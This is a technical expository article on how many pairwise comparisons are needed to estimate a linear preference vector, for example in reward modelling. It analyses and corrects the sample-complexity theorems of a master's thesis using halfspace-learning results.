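# How many pairwise comparisons it takes to learn a linear preference vector, with Gaussian and discrete features

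## What is estimated, from what data, and how error is measured

A linear preference vector is a list of weights that describes how much a person cares about each feature when choosing between options. A learner, meaning a statistician or a program, cannot observe the weights and must estimate them from a record of choices between two options at a time. The number of choices it needs depends mainly on how the features vary from option to option and on how consistently the person chooses.

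Suppose a chatbot writes two answers to the same question, and a scoring program rates each from 0 to 5 on length and on clarity. The first answer is long and clear, with scores (4, 4). The second is short and slightly less clear, with scores (1, 3). A person reads both answers without seeing the scores and picks the second. Michele Simeone's *A Theory-Driven Approach to Large Language Models Alignment with Human Feedback*, a 2025 master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, builds on comparisons of this kind and calls the list of scores for one option a context vector.

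Developers of language models collect large numbers of such choices to train a reward model, a program that scores new answers and so guides the chatbot's further training. Researchers also use pairwise choices to study moral preferences. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a typical question, in which a participant decides which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years. Patient B works 30 hours a week, has no dependents and has waited one year. Either patient would gain 25 years of life.

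### The comparison model

With n features, the context vectors of the two options are c₁ and c₂, each a list of n scores. The model assumes that utility is linear, so the person values an option with context vector c at c·v*, the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the matching weight in the preference vector v*. Someone who dislikes length and likes clarity might have v* = (−0.6, 0.8). The long answer, with scores (4, 4), is then worth −0.6·4 + 0.8·4 = 0.8, and the short one, with scores (1, 3), is worth −0.6·1 + 0.8·3 = 1.8. This person therefore values the short answer more, although the long one is clearer.

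The choice depends only on the gap between the two utilities, which equals x·v*, where x = c₁ − c₂ is the difference vector. Here x = (3, 1) and x·v* = −1. For the two patients, with the features in the order work hours, life years gained, dependents and years waiting, x = (−20, 0, 3, 4). Because the second entry is zero, this question on its own gives no information about the weight a participant gives to life years gained.

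The label y is +1 when the person picks the first option and −1 when the person picks the second. If the person always picks the option with the higher utility, y is the sign of x·v*. Multiplying v* by any positive number leaves every sign unchanged, so noise-free answers can determine the direction of v* but not its length. Simeone therefore fixes the length at 1, which makes v* a point on the unit sphere. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) instead requires non-negative weights that sum to 1. This also fixes the scale, but it cannot represent a person who dislikes a feature.

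Each noise-free answer restricts v* to one half of the sphere. Choosing the short answer means v* is among the unit vectors with 3v₁ + v₂ < 0, and a second answer would usually rule out part of that half. The unit vectors that agree with all the answers so far form the feasible region. Simeone's estimate of v* is the average of this region, rescaled to length 1.

The thesis makes two further assumptions that matter. The first is that exact ties, x·v* = 0, have probability zero. This holds for normally distributed scores but is doubtful for whole-number ratings, where two answers can easily get identical scores. The second is that the features of a single option are independent, which rules out, for example, a tendency for long answers to be less clear. Simeone defends the assumption of linear utility by arguing that one can choose features that make it approximately true.

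### Noise-free and random answers

People are inconsistent in their choices, especially when two options are close. Random utility models account for this by adding a separate random disturbance to each option's utility before the comparison. In Ge and colleagues' formulation, the person picks the first option with probability F(x·v*), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the two disturbances. F equals 1/2 at zero, so the person is equally likely to pick either of two equally good options.

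A logistic curve for F gives the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y = +1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β x·v*)).

Thurstone's model is P(y = +1 | x) = Φ(β x·v*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. It is close to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses a logistic curve instead of Φ, because Φ(t) and the logistic curve at 1.7t never differ by more than about 0.01. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes Bradley–Terry as the predominant approach, but points out that real comparisons, including those labeled by AI systems, need not come from underlying scores.

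The number β is the signal strength. In the chatbot example, where the utility gap is −1, a person picks the long answer half the time at β = 0, 27% of the time at β = 1, and about one time in 22,000 at β = 10. Across random comparisons, a person with β = 10 goes against their own preference more often than this, because many of the gaps are much smaller. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression with normal design* (Hsu and Mazumdar, 2024) shows that when x is standard normal, the share of such answers is at most √(2/π)/β, which is about 8% at β = 10.

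In the Bradley–Terry formula, β and v* appear only as a product, so the strength of a preference can be estimated from the pattern of inconsistency in random answers, but not from noise-free ones. Hsu and Mazumdar treat β as a property of the setting and estimate only the direction v*. This makes the noise-free and random cases comparable, since the unknown is the same unit vector in both and β = ∞ gives back the noise-free model.

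Other fields study the same problem under different names. With noise-free answers, the learner looks for a plane through the origin that separates the difference vectors with y = +1 from those with y = −1. Learning theorists call this learning a halfspace, and engineers call it one-bit compressed sensing. *Dimension reduction by random hyperplane tessellations* (Plan and Vershynin, 2011) describes one-bit compressed sensing as recovering a signal from the signs of linear measurements. With Bradley–Terry answers, the problem is logistic regression without a constant term. A theorem from any of these fields also applies to pairwise comparisons if its assumptions about x hold.

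### How the difference vectors vary

Suppose the two options are independent draws from one normal distribution N(μ, Σ). Here μ lists the average scores, and the covariance matrix Σ records how widely each feature varies and how the features move together. The mean of x is μ − μ = 0. Changing the sign of c₂ does not change its covariance, and the covariances of independent vectors add, so the covariance of x is Σ + Σ = 2Σ. A difference of independent normal vectors is again normal, which gives

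x ~ N(0, 2Σ).

When both answers come from the same source, their average length or clarity does not affect the comparisons. Swapping the two answers turns x into −x, so x is symmetric around zero even if the features are not normally distributed. A non-zero mean, μ₁ − μ₂, arises when the answers come from different sources, such as when the first answer always comes from a newer chatbot.

Simeone's thesis analyses three cases that differ in what they assume about x. In the first, x is an isotropic Gaussian, with mean zero, the same variance in every direction and no correlations. The size of this variance does not affect noise-free answers, and with random answers one can absorb it into β. In the second, x is a non-isotropic Gaussian, so some features vary more than others or the mean is not zero. In the third, the discrete case, the scores are whole numbers, which Simeone models as binomial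 counts, like the number of heads in d tosses of a possibly biased coin.

### Recovering the weights and predicting the choices

We can judge an estimate v̂ by how close it is to v* or by how well it predicts the person's future choices. Keswani and colleagues name both as aims of preference elicitation, and which one matters depends on the use. An ethics board that wants to know whether people give weight to a patient's dependents needs accurate weights. For a reward model, ordering the answers correctly is usually enough, so *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) defines accuracy as the probability that the learned and target rewards order a random pair the same way.

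The natural measure of closeness is the angular error θ, the angle between v̂ and v*. Many theorems use the straight-line distance instead, which for unit vectors is

‖v̂ − v*‖ = 2 sin(θ/2).

For small angles the two are almost the same. At θ = 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees, the distance is 0.09996.

For isotropic Gaussian x, measuring error by the angle θ between v̂ and v* is equivalent to measuring it by prediction, because the two vectors disagree on exactly a fraction θ/π of comparisons. The signs of x·v̂ and x·v* depend only on the perpendicular projection of x onto the plane containing both vectors. An isotropic Gaussian has the same distribution after any rotation, so the direction of this projection is uniform on the circle. The vector v* gives y = +1 when the projection points within 90 degrees of v*, which is half the circle, and v̂ gives y = +1 on a half rotated from that one by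 θ. The two vectors therefore disagree on two opposite arcs, each of angle θ, which make up 2θ/2π = θ/π of the circle.

An angular error of 1.8 degrees therefore means one wrong prediction in a hundred, and 18 degrees means one in ten. Plan and Vershynin derive the identity from rotation invariance, a stronger condition than equal variances. If the two features of x are independent and each is +1 or −1 with probability one half, their variances are equal and their correlation is zero. But the weights (0.99, 0.14) and (0.8, 0.6) then predict the same choice every time, because the sign of the first feature always determines the choice. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that, with noise-free answers, a moderate number of comparisons is enough for good prediction whatever the distribution of x, but for some distributions no practical number is enough to recover the weights.

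When answers are random, one also has to say what the learner should predict. Ge and colleagues count errors against the person's true preference. Hsu and Mazumdar count them against the noisy answers, so that even v* makes mistakes and the relevant quantity is the excess of v̂'s error rate over that of v*. They show that for standard normal x

‖v̂ − v*‖ ≤ π · (excess error rate) + 2√(2π)/β.

As β goes to infinity, the last term vanishes and the rest agrees with the θ/π identity. At β = 10, the last term alone is about 0.5, so even with perfect prediction the inequality guarantees only a rough estimate of the weights.

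### Sample complexity and four tools

Fix a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The sample complexity is the smallest number of comparisons k for which some method of estimation achieves

P(‖v̂ − v*‖ < ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

whatever the true v*. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and isotropic features, this asks for an estimate that, 19 times out of 20, lies within about 5.7 degrees of the truth and so mispredicts at most 3.2% of noise-free choices. To prove that k comparisons are enough, one has to analyse only a single method. To prove that fewer will not do, one has to rule out every method. Simeone derives bounds of the first sort, which may lie well above the true requirement.

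The derivations use four standard results from probability. The union bound states that the chance of at least one of several bad events is no more than the sum of their separate chances:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₘ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₘ).

The events need not be independent. To keep the total risk below δ, it is enough to keep each of m risks below δ/m.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average can stray from its expected value. If Z̄ is the average of m independent quantities, each between a and b, then

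P(|Z̄ − E Z̄| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²/(b − a)²).

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how often a person picks the longer of two answers, to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Setting the right-hand side of the bound to 0.05 gives 185 comparisons. If the researcher wants ten such estimates at once, one for each feature, the union bound replaces 0.05 with 0.005, and the number rises only to 300. Because the bound shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, most sample sizes depend on the failure probability δ through its logarithm.

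The chi-square tail bound does a similar job for the squared length of a random vector. If S is the sum of the squares of n independent standard normal variables, its mean is n, and for every t > 0

P(S ≥ n + 2√(nt) + 2t) ≤ exp(−t).

For n = 10 and t = 3, the bound implies that S exceeds 27 with probability at most 5%. The exact threshold for 5% is 18.3, so the simple formula overestimates it.

The Berry–Esseen theorem measures how well a normal curve approximates a sum. Take m independent quantities with the same distribution, mean μ and variance σ², and let ρ be the expected value of |Z₁ − μ|³. Then for every t

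|P((Z₁ + … + Zₘ − mμ)/(σ√m) ≤ t) − Φ(t)| ≤ Cρ/(σ³√m),

where C is a constant smaller than 1/2. For the number of heads in m fair coin tosses, ρ/σ³ = 1 and the error is at most 0.5/√m, or 0.05 for 100 tosses. Little improvement is possible. The chance of exactly 50 heads is about 8%, while a normal curve gives every single value probability zero, so the two cumulative curves must differ by about 0.04 somewhere. If m is the number of steps on a rating scale, asking the person more questions does nothing to reduce this error.

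## Two features and noise-free answers: a complete calculation

With two features, the preference vector v* is a point on a circle, so a single angle describes it. If the answers are noise-free and x is an isotropic Gaussian, a short calculation gives the exact sample complexity.

### How the answers narrow the arc

The person in the chatbot example has weights v* = (−0.6, 0.8) for length and clarity. This vector points at 126.9 degrees, measured anticlockwise from the length axis. In the comparison with x = (3, 1), the line perpendicular to x cuts the circle at 108.4 and 288.4 degrees. The person picked the short answer, so v* lies on the half circle that runs anticlockwise from the first point to the second.

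Suppose that in the next pair the first answer is one point longer and two points clearer, so x = (1, 2). Then x·v* = 1, and the person picks the first answer. The new boundary line cuts the circle at 153.4 and 333.4 degrees, so only the arc from 108.4 to 153.4 degrees agrees with both choices. A third pair with x = (2, −1) has its boundary points at 63.4 and 243.4 degrees. Both are outside the arc, so the learner can already predict the person's choice and gains nothing from seeing it.

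The feasible region remains a single arc after every further comparison. Its endpoints are the nearest boundary points on either side of v*.

The method Simeone calls the Cutting Plane Preference Learner averages this region and rescales the result. In the example, the average of the 45-degree arc lies 0.97 from the center of the circle, in the direction of the arc's midpoint. Rescaling moves it out to the circle at 130.9 degrees, which gives v̂ = (−0.66, 0.76), about four degrees from v*. For a new pair of answers, the learner suggests the first if x·v̂ is positive and the second otherwise. Simeone chooses the middle because v* might lie at either end of the region, and the midpoint minimizes the largest possible error, which is L/2 on an arc of width L.

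### Why every boundary angle is equally likely

Write x in polar coordinates as (r cos ψ, r sin ψ). If both features of x have variance 1, the density of x is (1/2π) exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2). A small area dx₁ dx₂ becomes r dr dψ, so the joint density of r and ψ is

(1/2π) · r exp(−r²/2).

The angle ψ does not appear in this expression. Integrating over r from 0 to infinity leaves 1/(2π), so x is equally likely to point in any direction between −π and π. The boundary line is perpendicular to x, so its direction is uniform too. A different variance would rescale r without changing ψ.

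Simeone's proof uses the same argument, but the thesis states the result for the ordinary arctangent of x₂/x₁ and gives its range as −π to π. The ratio is the same for x and −x, so the ordinary arctangent only covers −π/2 to π/2, where it is uniform. This looks like a slip of notation, but it matters for counting comparisons. A line through the center looks the same after half a turn, so its possible orientations span a range of π rather than 2π.

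### The bound in the thesis

Simeone asks how many comparisons it takes to place at least one boundary within φ/2 of v* on each side, which makes the feasible arc at most φ wide. According to Theorem 4.1 of the thesis, this happens with probability at least 1 − δ if

k ≥ (4π/φ) ln(2/δ).

The proof represents each comparison by one point, uniform on the full circle. Let A be the event that at least one of the k points falls within φ/2 of v* on the left, and B the same event on the right. The proof begins with

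P(A and B) ≥ P(A) · P(B),

for which Simeone appeals to independence. One point misses a stretch of length φ/2 with probability (2π − φ/2)/2π = 1 − φ/4π. All k points miss it with probability q = (1 − φ/4π)^k. Hence

P(A) · P(B) = (1 − q)² = 1 − 2q + q² ≥ 1 − 2q.

The right-hand side is at least 1 − δ when 2q ≤ δ. Taking logarithms turns this condition into

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / ln(1/(1 − φ/4π)).

Since ln(1/(1 − z)) is at least z for z between 0 and 1, replacing the logarithm in the denominator with φ/4π can only raise the requirement, and this gives the bound in the theorem. Simeone then uses φ as an upper bound on the distance ‖v̂ − v*‖, because a chord is never longer than its arc.

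For φ = 0.1 radians and δ = 0.05, the bound gives 463.6, or 464 comparisons.

### Two repairs

The opening inequality is false. Each point that falls to the left of v* leaves one fewer that can fall to the right, so A and B occur together less often than they would if they were independent. With a single comparison, for example, P(A and B) is zero while P(A) · P(B) is positive.

The theorem survives because the union bound leads to the same place without independence:

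P(A and B) ≥ 1 − P(not A) − P(not B) = 1 − 2q.

This is the expression that Simeone obtains after dropping q², and the rest of the proof stands.

The other repair improves the bound. Each boundary line cuts the circle at two opposite points, and either of them can limit the feasible arc. The chance that a comparison places a boundary in a given stretch of length φ/2 is therefore φ/2π, twice the value in the thesis. With this change the same steps give

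k ≥ (2π/φ) ln(2/δ),

which is 232 comparisons in the example. Little slack remains in this bound. The exact probability of missing at least one side is 2(1 − φ/2π)^k − (1 − φ/π)^k, and it first drops below 5% at k = 230. With 464 comparisons it is about 0.12%, so someone who followed the thesis would collect twice the data for a far smaller risk than they had asked for.

In *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, Kontorovich and Larsen (2026) derive the corrected bound more generally, for any distribution of x in the plane. They bound the error rate on new comparisons of every feasible vector, meaning every vector that agrees with all k answers. If a vector lies at an angle t to one side of v*, the two disagree when x points into either of two opposite arcs of width t. These arcs only grow as t increases, so it is enough to consider the smallest t at which the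 probability of disagreement reaches some level η. For a feasible vector on that side to have an error rate above η, all k comparisons must have missed this pair of arcs, which happens with probability at most (1 − η)^k. By a union bound over the two sides, the probability that any feasible vector has an error rate above η is at most 2(1 − η)^k. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every feasible vector has an error rate of at most ln(2/δ)/k.

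For isotropic Gaussian x, a vector's error rate is its angle from v* divided by π, so the feasible arc extends at most π ln(2/δ)/k to each side of v*. This is again the corrected bound. The standard theory for classes of this kind gives an error bound with an extra factor of about ln k. Kontorovich and Larsen avoid this factor because the arcs are nested, which leaves only two events to consider.

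### The exact size of the feasible region

Let a and b be the angles from v* to the nearest boundary on the left and on the right. A boundary line has orientations filling a range of π, so it misses a stretch of length t beside v* with probability 1 − t/π. The k lines are independent, which gives the gap law:

P(a > t) = (1 − t/π)^k, for t between 0 and π.

The same law holds for b. It is a standard result about random points on a line. Das and Maiti (2021), in *Uniform spacings*, review the case of k uniform points on an interval of length 1, which leave k + 1 gaps with an average length of 1/(k + 1). To apply this here, treat the orientations as a circle of length π and cut it open at v*. The gaps at the two ends are a and b, each with mean π/(k + 1), so the feasible arc has expected length

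E(a + b) = 2π/(k + 1).

This is almost twice π/k, the average distance between neighboring boundary points. Bogomolny's *Expectation of Interval Length on Circle* explains the doubling with a symmetry argument. The fixed point v* and the k random points together divide the circle into k + 1 arcs of equal expected length. Removing v* merges the two arcs beside it into one. In other words, a fixed point is more likely to fall into a long arc than a short one.

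The expected arc is 0.027 radians wide with 232 comparisons and 0.0135 with 464, both far below the target of φ = 0.1. The expected arc already meets the target at k = 62, but with 62 comparisons there are boundaries within 0.05 of v* on both sides only 39% of the time. Most of the difference between 62 and 232 comes from the factor ln(2/δ) = 3.7, which is there because the guarantee must hold 95% of the time.

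The expected arc length also shows how quickly new answers become less useful. A new boundary falls inside an arc of length L with probability L/π, so after k comparisons the chance that the next one shrinks the arc is 2/(k + 1) on average. After 99 comparisons it is 2%. Summing these chances shows that only about 11 of the first 232 answers are expected to shrink the arc. Simeone saw the same slowdown in tests on rating data. The thesis summary plots the error against the number of comparisons on a logarithmic scale because the earliest comparisons account for most of the drop in error.

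### How accurate the midpoint is

Neither bound above uses the fact that the learner picks the middle of the arc. The midpoint lies at an angle |a − b|/2 from v*, so gaps of similar size nearly cancel. If both boundaries are within φ/2 of v*, the midpoint is within φ/4 of it.

The exact distribution of this error follows from the gap law. For a to exceed b by more than u, no boundary may fall within u of v* on the left, and this has probability (1 − u/π)^k. Given that this stretch is empty, delete it and close up the circle. The k boundaries are uniform on what remains, so the left gap is the larger one with probability one half. The same reasoning applies with left and right exchanged, and adding the two cases gives P(|a − b| > u) = (1 − u/π)^k. Setting u = 2ε,

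P(angular error of the midpoint > ε) = (1 − 2ε/π)^k.

So k ≥ (π/2ε) ln(1/δ) comparisons are enough. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the exact formula gives 46 comparisons, while the thesis, which uses φ as its bound on the error, gives 464. Of this tenfold difference, a factor of 2 comes from the opposite boundary points, a factor of 4 from the position of the midpoint, and the rest from having ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ).

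No other method can improve on 46 comparisons for every v*. If v* is drawn uniformly from the circle, then after k noise-free answers it is equally likely to be anywhere on the feasible arc, and no guess has more of the arc within ε of it than the midpoint does. The midpoint therefore has the lowest average failure probability of any method. Its failure probability is the same for every v*, so a method that did better for every v* would have a lower average, which is impossible. For two isotropic Gaussian features, the sample complexity is thus the smallest k for which (1 − 2ε/π)^k ≤ δ.

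### Why the error falls as 1/k

Ten times as many comparisons make the expected arc about ten times narrower. This is unusually fast, because most statistical estimates are averages, whose error falls only as 1/√k. The errors in k individual measurements have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum grows as √k, and dividing by k to get the average leaves an error proportional to 1/√k.

The feasible arc ends at the closest boundary on each side of v*. The k boundaries have an average density of k/π per radian, including near v*, so each of these two is typically about π/k from v*.

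*Error bounds for consistent reconstruction* (Powell and Whitehouse, 2014) illustrates the difference with a single unknown number. Each measurement adds an error uniform between −w and w, so the true value must lie within w of every measurement. After N measurements, the possible values form an interval. The distance from the true value to the farther end of the interval has a mean square of 14w²/((N + 1)(N + 2)). The average of the measurements has a mean squared error of w²/(3N). For w = 1 and N = 100, the typical errors (the square roots of these figures) are 0.037 for the farther end of the interval and 0.058 for the average. At N = 10,000, they are 0.0004 and 0.006.

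Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, prove a similar result for preferences. Their learner sees pairs of random draws from a distribution with an unknown parameter, and learns which draw in each pair is more probable under the true parameter. If the distribution is normal with unknown mean, each preference shows whether the mean lies above or below the midpoint of the two draws. The means that agree with all the preferences form an interval between the nearest midpoints on either side of the true mean, and its length falls as 1/k. They also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no estimator can converge faster in that problem.

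The faster rate depends on the method as well as the data. Jourdan and colleagues also analyze an estimator that fits a smooth logistic curve to the same noise-free preferences. It weighs the preferences against one another instead of treating each as a constraint the estimate must satisfy, and its error falls only as 1/√k. Enforcing every constraint is safe only if every answer is correct, because a single wrong answer can permanently exclude v* from the feasible region.

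## Many features and noise-free answers

With three features, the preference vector v* is a point on an ordinary sphere. Each noise-free answer cuts the sphere along a great circle and rules out one half, so the feasible region is a polygon with curved sides. With n features, the cuts are hyperplanes through the origin, which are flat surfaces of dimension n − 1. The region can then have very many corners, and its size has no formula as simple as the one for the arc.

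The growth rate is nevertheless known. For isotropic Gaussian features, the sample complexity grows in proportion to n/ε, plus a term of order ln(1/δ)/ε for the confidence. The lower bound comes from counting answer patterns, and the upper bound holds for any method that returns a feasible vector.

### A lower bound from counting

An estimate can depend only on the comparisons and the answers to them. For a fixed set of k comparisons, a learner therefore cannot produce more estimates than there are possible answer patterns. In principle k answers can form 2^k patterns, but linear preferences produce only a few of these. All the vectors in one region of the cut-up sphere give the same answers, so there are exactly as many patterns as regions. With three features, k great circles cut the sphere into at most k² − k + 2 regions. Ten comparisons thus allow 92 patterns out of 1,024. For n features,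 the number of patterns is at most

2(ek/(n − 1))^(n−1).

The sphere also contains many directions that are far apart. Take the flat ball of radius 1 and dimension n − 1 that lies inside the equator, and place points in it at least ε apart until no more will fit. Balls of radius ε around these points cover the flat ball, so comparing volumes gives at least (1/ε)^(n−1) points. Moving each point straight up onto the sphere cannot bring any two closer together.

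Philip Long combined these two counts in 1995, and Hsu and Mazumdar restate the argument with explicit constants. Choose (1/2ε)^(n−1) directions that are at least 2ε apart, and suppose that a learner gets within ε of the truth at least half the time, whatever the truth is. Draw one random set of comparisons and work out the answers that each of the chosen directions would give. On average, the learner would recover at least half of the directions from their answers. But two directions with identical answers lead to the same estimate, which cannot be within ε of both. The number of directions recovered is therefore no larger than the number of patterns:

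½ · (1/2ε)^(n−1) ≤ 2(ek/(n − 1))^(n−1).

Taking the (n − 1)th root gives

k ≥ (n − 1)/(2eε) · 4^(−1/(n−1)).

The last factor is never less than 1/4, which leads to the simpler bound that Hsu and Mazumdar state:

k ≥ (n − 1)/(8eε).

With many features, the last factor is close to 1, and the full version is almost four times stronger. For 100 features and ε = 0.1, the simple version requires 46 comparisons and the full version 180.

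The confidence term can be derived from just two directions that are 2ε apart. They give different answers to a random comparison with probability about 2ε/π. With probability (1 − 2ε/π)^k, all k answers are the same for both directions, and the learner must then fail for at least one of them. Keeping the failure probability below δ for both directions therefore takes at least about (π/2ε) ln(1/2δ) comparisons, regardless of the number of features. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 35 comparisons.

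These bounds rule out a method that works for every v*, but not one that does well for most people and badly for a few. Maurer and Pontil, in *A Uniform Lower Error Bound for Half-Space Learning*, rule out that possibility too for methods that treat all directions alike, so that rotating the data rotates the estimate in the same way. Their lower bound on the error holds for every true vector, and the probability of doing better shrinks exponentially. They assume that x is uniform on the sphere or has a related distribution. For noise-free answers, this covers the isotropic Gaussian, because only the direction of x affects the answer. A learner with data from similar people need not treat all directions alike, and Maurer and Pontil suggest using their bound to judge whether such prior knowledge is worthwhile.

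### Why every vector that fits the answers is close

A vector at angle θ from v* mispredicts a fraction θ/π of comparisons, so it fits the answers to k random comparisons with probability (1 − θ/π)^k. For θ = 0.1 and k = 500, this is about one in ten million. But the sphere contains infinitely many such vectors, so a union bound over them is useless.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a way around this in 1971 by considering a hypothetical second batch of k comparisons. If k is at least 8/η, a bad vector, meaning one that mispredicts more than a fraction η of comparisons, makes at least ηk/2 mistakes in the second batch with probability at least one half. So if bad vectors often made no mistakes in the first batch, there would often be a vector with no mistakes in the first batch and at least ηk/2 in the second.

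Such a split is unlikely. Take all 2k comparisons together and divide them into two batches at random. If a vector makes m mistakes in total, the probability that all of them land in the second batch is at most 2^(−m). On 2k comparisons there are at most 2(2ek/(n − 1))^(n−1) patterns of answers, so the union bound now has a finite number of cases to cover. The probability that any vector with an error rate above η fits the first k answers is at most

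4(2ek/(n − 1))^(n−1) · 2^(−ηk/2).

For isotropic Gaussian x, an angular error of ε corresponds to η = ε/π. The first factor grows as a power of k, while the second shrinks exponentially. The second wins once k is of order

(n ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

From then on every feasible vector is within ε of v*, including the worst one.

The constants in this proof are poor. For 100 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression above falls below 0.05 only at about 75,000 comparisons, more than 400 times the lower bound of 180.

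### Removing the logarithm

The factor ln(1/ε) arises because the union bound counts every pattern as if it belonged to a vector whose error only just exceeds the tolerance. In fact, vectors far from v* are ruled out much sooner, and those close to v* produce far fewer patterns in total.

In 2003, Long published an upper bound without the logarithm for x uniform in a ball, but left open whether a practical algorithm could achieve this rate. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, showed that any algorithm that returns a vector fitting all the answers achieves it. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, finds such a vector efficiently.

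Their proof tracks the feasible region as it shrinks. Suppose every vector that fits the answers so far is within a small angle α of v*, and let w be one of them. Comparisons where |x·w| is large are almost useless for telling w from v*. If x is standard normal and w is at angle α from v*, about 98% of the comparisons on which w and v* disagree have |x·w| at most 2α. Only a fraction of about 1.6α of all comparisons falls in this band, and w and v* disagree on about one in five of those, however small α is.

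To halve α, it is therefore enough to push the error rate inside the band below a fixed constant. Because this target does not depend on ε, it takes only about n comparisons from the band, plus a term for the confidence. About one comparison in 1/α falls in the band, so the whole round takes of order n/α comparisons. As α halves from round to round, the costs add up to

n + 2n + 4n + … + n/ε < 2n/ε.

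The last round uses about as many comparisons as all the earlier ones combined, so summing the rounds adds no logarithmic factor. Balcan and Long also give the later rounds a larger share of the failure probability, which keeps the confidence term at ln(1/δ)/ε.

The learner does not have to carry out these rounds. A vector that fits all the answers also fits the ones inside each band, so the argument applies to it automatically. The result is that

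k ≥ C(n + ln(1/δ))/ε

comparisons are enough, where C is a constant whose value Balcan and Long do not work out.

Their theorem concerns prediction error and covers every log-concave distribution with mean zero and at least four features. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave, as with normal distributions and uniform distributions on convex sets. They also prove a lower bound of the same order for each of these distributions, so neither n/ε nor ln(1/δ)/ε can be improved by more than a constant factor.

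Some condition on the distribution of x is necessary, because Kontorovich and Larsen construct distributions for which, with constant probability, some vector fits all k answers and still has an error rate of order n ln(k/n)/k. Their construction works for three or more features, where the vectors' mistakes are no longer nested as they are with two.

### The square-root bound in the thesis

Simeone arrives at a slower rate of growth than the lower bound allows. According to Theorem 4.2 of the thesis, the error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

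k ≥ √⌈n/2⌉ · ln(2⌈n/2⌉/δ) · 4π/ε,

where ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. Apart from the logarithm, this grows as √n.

The proof splits the features into pairs, such as length with clarity and politeness with accuracy. By the two-feature theorem, enough comparisons determine the angle within each pair to within φ. Pythagoras' theorem then gives a total error of at most √⌈n/2⌉ · φ. Setting this bound equal to ε and dividing δ among the pairs gives the formula.

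The two-feature theorem, however, requires answers that depend on those two features alone. With four features, x·v* is a sum s₁ + s₂, where s₁ comes from length and clarity and s₂ from politeness and accuracy. If s₁ = −1 and s₂ = 3, the sum is 2, so the person picks the first option. A learner that treats this answer as depending only on length and clarity concludes that s₁ is positive and rules out the person's true weights.

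This would happen often. If v* gives equal weight to m pairs, the sign of one pair's contribution differs from the answer in a fraction arccos(1/√m)/π of comparisons, which is 25% for two pairs and 45% for fifty. With 100 features, an answer predicts the sign of any one pair's contribution barely better than chance.

Even a separate answer for every pair would not fix the proof, because the angles within the pairs do not determine v*. The vectors (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) have the same angle in both pairs, but a person with the first vector cares more about politeness than length, and a person with the second cares more about length. The inequality in the proof implies that the distance between these vectors is zero, but it is about 0.28.

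The formula and the lower bound are both proportional to 1/ε, so their crossing point does not depend on ε. The formula falls below (n − 1)/(8eε) at about 14 million features for δ = 0.05 and about 11 million for δ = 0.5. The full version of the lower bound reduces the first figure to about 620,000. The theorem is false beyond these points. With fewer features, the number of comparisons it gives may still be large enough, but the proof does not establish this.

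Simulations as small as those in the thesis could not have exposed the problem. Simeone simulated the constraints only in two and three dimensions, where one can draw the feasible region. With two features, the theorem is correct. With three features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 779 comparisons, far more than needed, so a simulation would produce an error well below 0.1 and appear to confirm the theorem. Distinguishing growth in √n from growth in n would require measuring how many comparisons are necessary for a range of much larger n.

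### Which feasible vector to choose

The upper bound covers every feasible vector, but some are better than others. Suppose, as with two features, that v* is drawn uniformly, so that after k noise-free answers it is equally likely to be anywhere in the feasible region. Let c be the average of the region. For any unit vector v̂, the expected squared distance to v* is

E‖v̂ − v*‖² = 2 − 2 v̂·c,

which is smallest when v̂ points in the direction of c. Simeone's estimator, the average rescaled to length 1, is therefore the Bayes-optimal choice for squared distance, meaning the one with the lowest average error. By the same argument as for the midpoint of the arc, no other method can have a lower expected squared error for all v*.

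If we instead draw a vector at random from the region, it and v* are independent draws from the same distribution, so the expected squared distance between them is exactly twice that between v* and the average c. Once the region is small, rescaling c barely changes it. The random vector is then typically √2 times as far from v* as the center is, so reaching the same accuracy with it takes about 41% more comparisons.

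In 1991, Manfred Opper and David Haussler used non-rigorous methods from statistical physics to calculate the size of these errors when n and k grow together in a fixed ratio. When k/n is large, a random feasible vector mispredicts a fraction of about 0.62 n/k of new comparisons. The best possible predictor, which gives the answer that most feasible vectors give, mispredicts about 0.44 n/k. With many features, this majority vote almost always agrees with the center of the feasible region, because the values of x·v across the region are spread nearly symmetrically around x·c. In 2019, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues proved the formula for the optimal error for a broad class of models that includes this one.

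Multiplying by π turns these error rates into angles:

- random feasible vector: θ ≈ 1.96 n/k
- center of the region: θ ≈ 1.39 n/k

The approximation is meant for large n. With two features, the exact average error of the midpoint is π/(2(k + 1)), or about 1.57/k, but the formula for the center gives 2.78/k.

The table gives rounded numbers of comparisons for ε = 0.1. The lower bound is the full version, the two middle columns use the learning curves, and the last column uses the thesis formula with δ = 0.05.

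| Features | Lower bound | Center of region | Random feasible vector | Thesis formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 139 | 196 | 1,490 |
| 100 | 180 | 1,390 | 1,960 | 6,750 |
| 1,000 | 1,840 | 13,900 | 19,600 | 27,800 |
| 10,000 | 18,400 | 139,000 | 196,000 | 108,000 |

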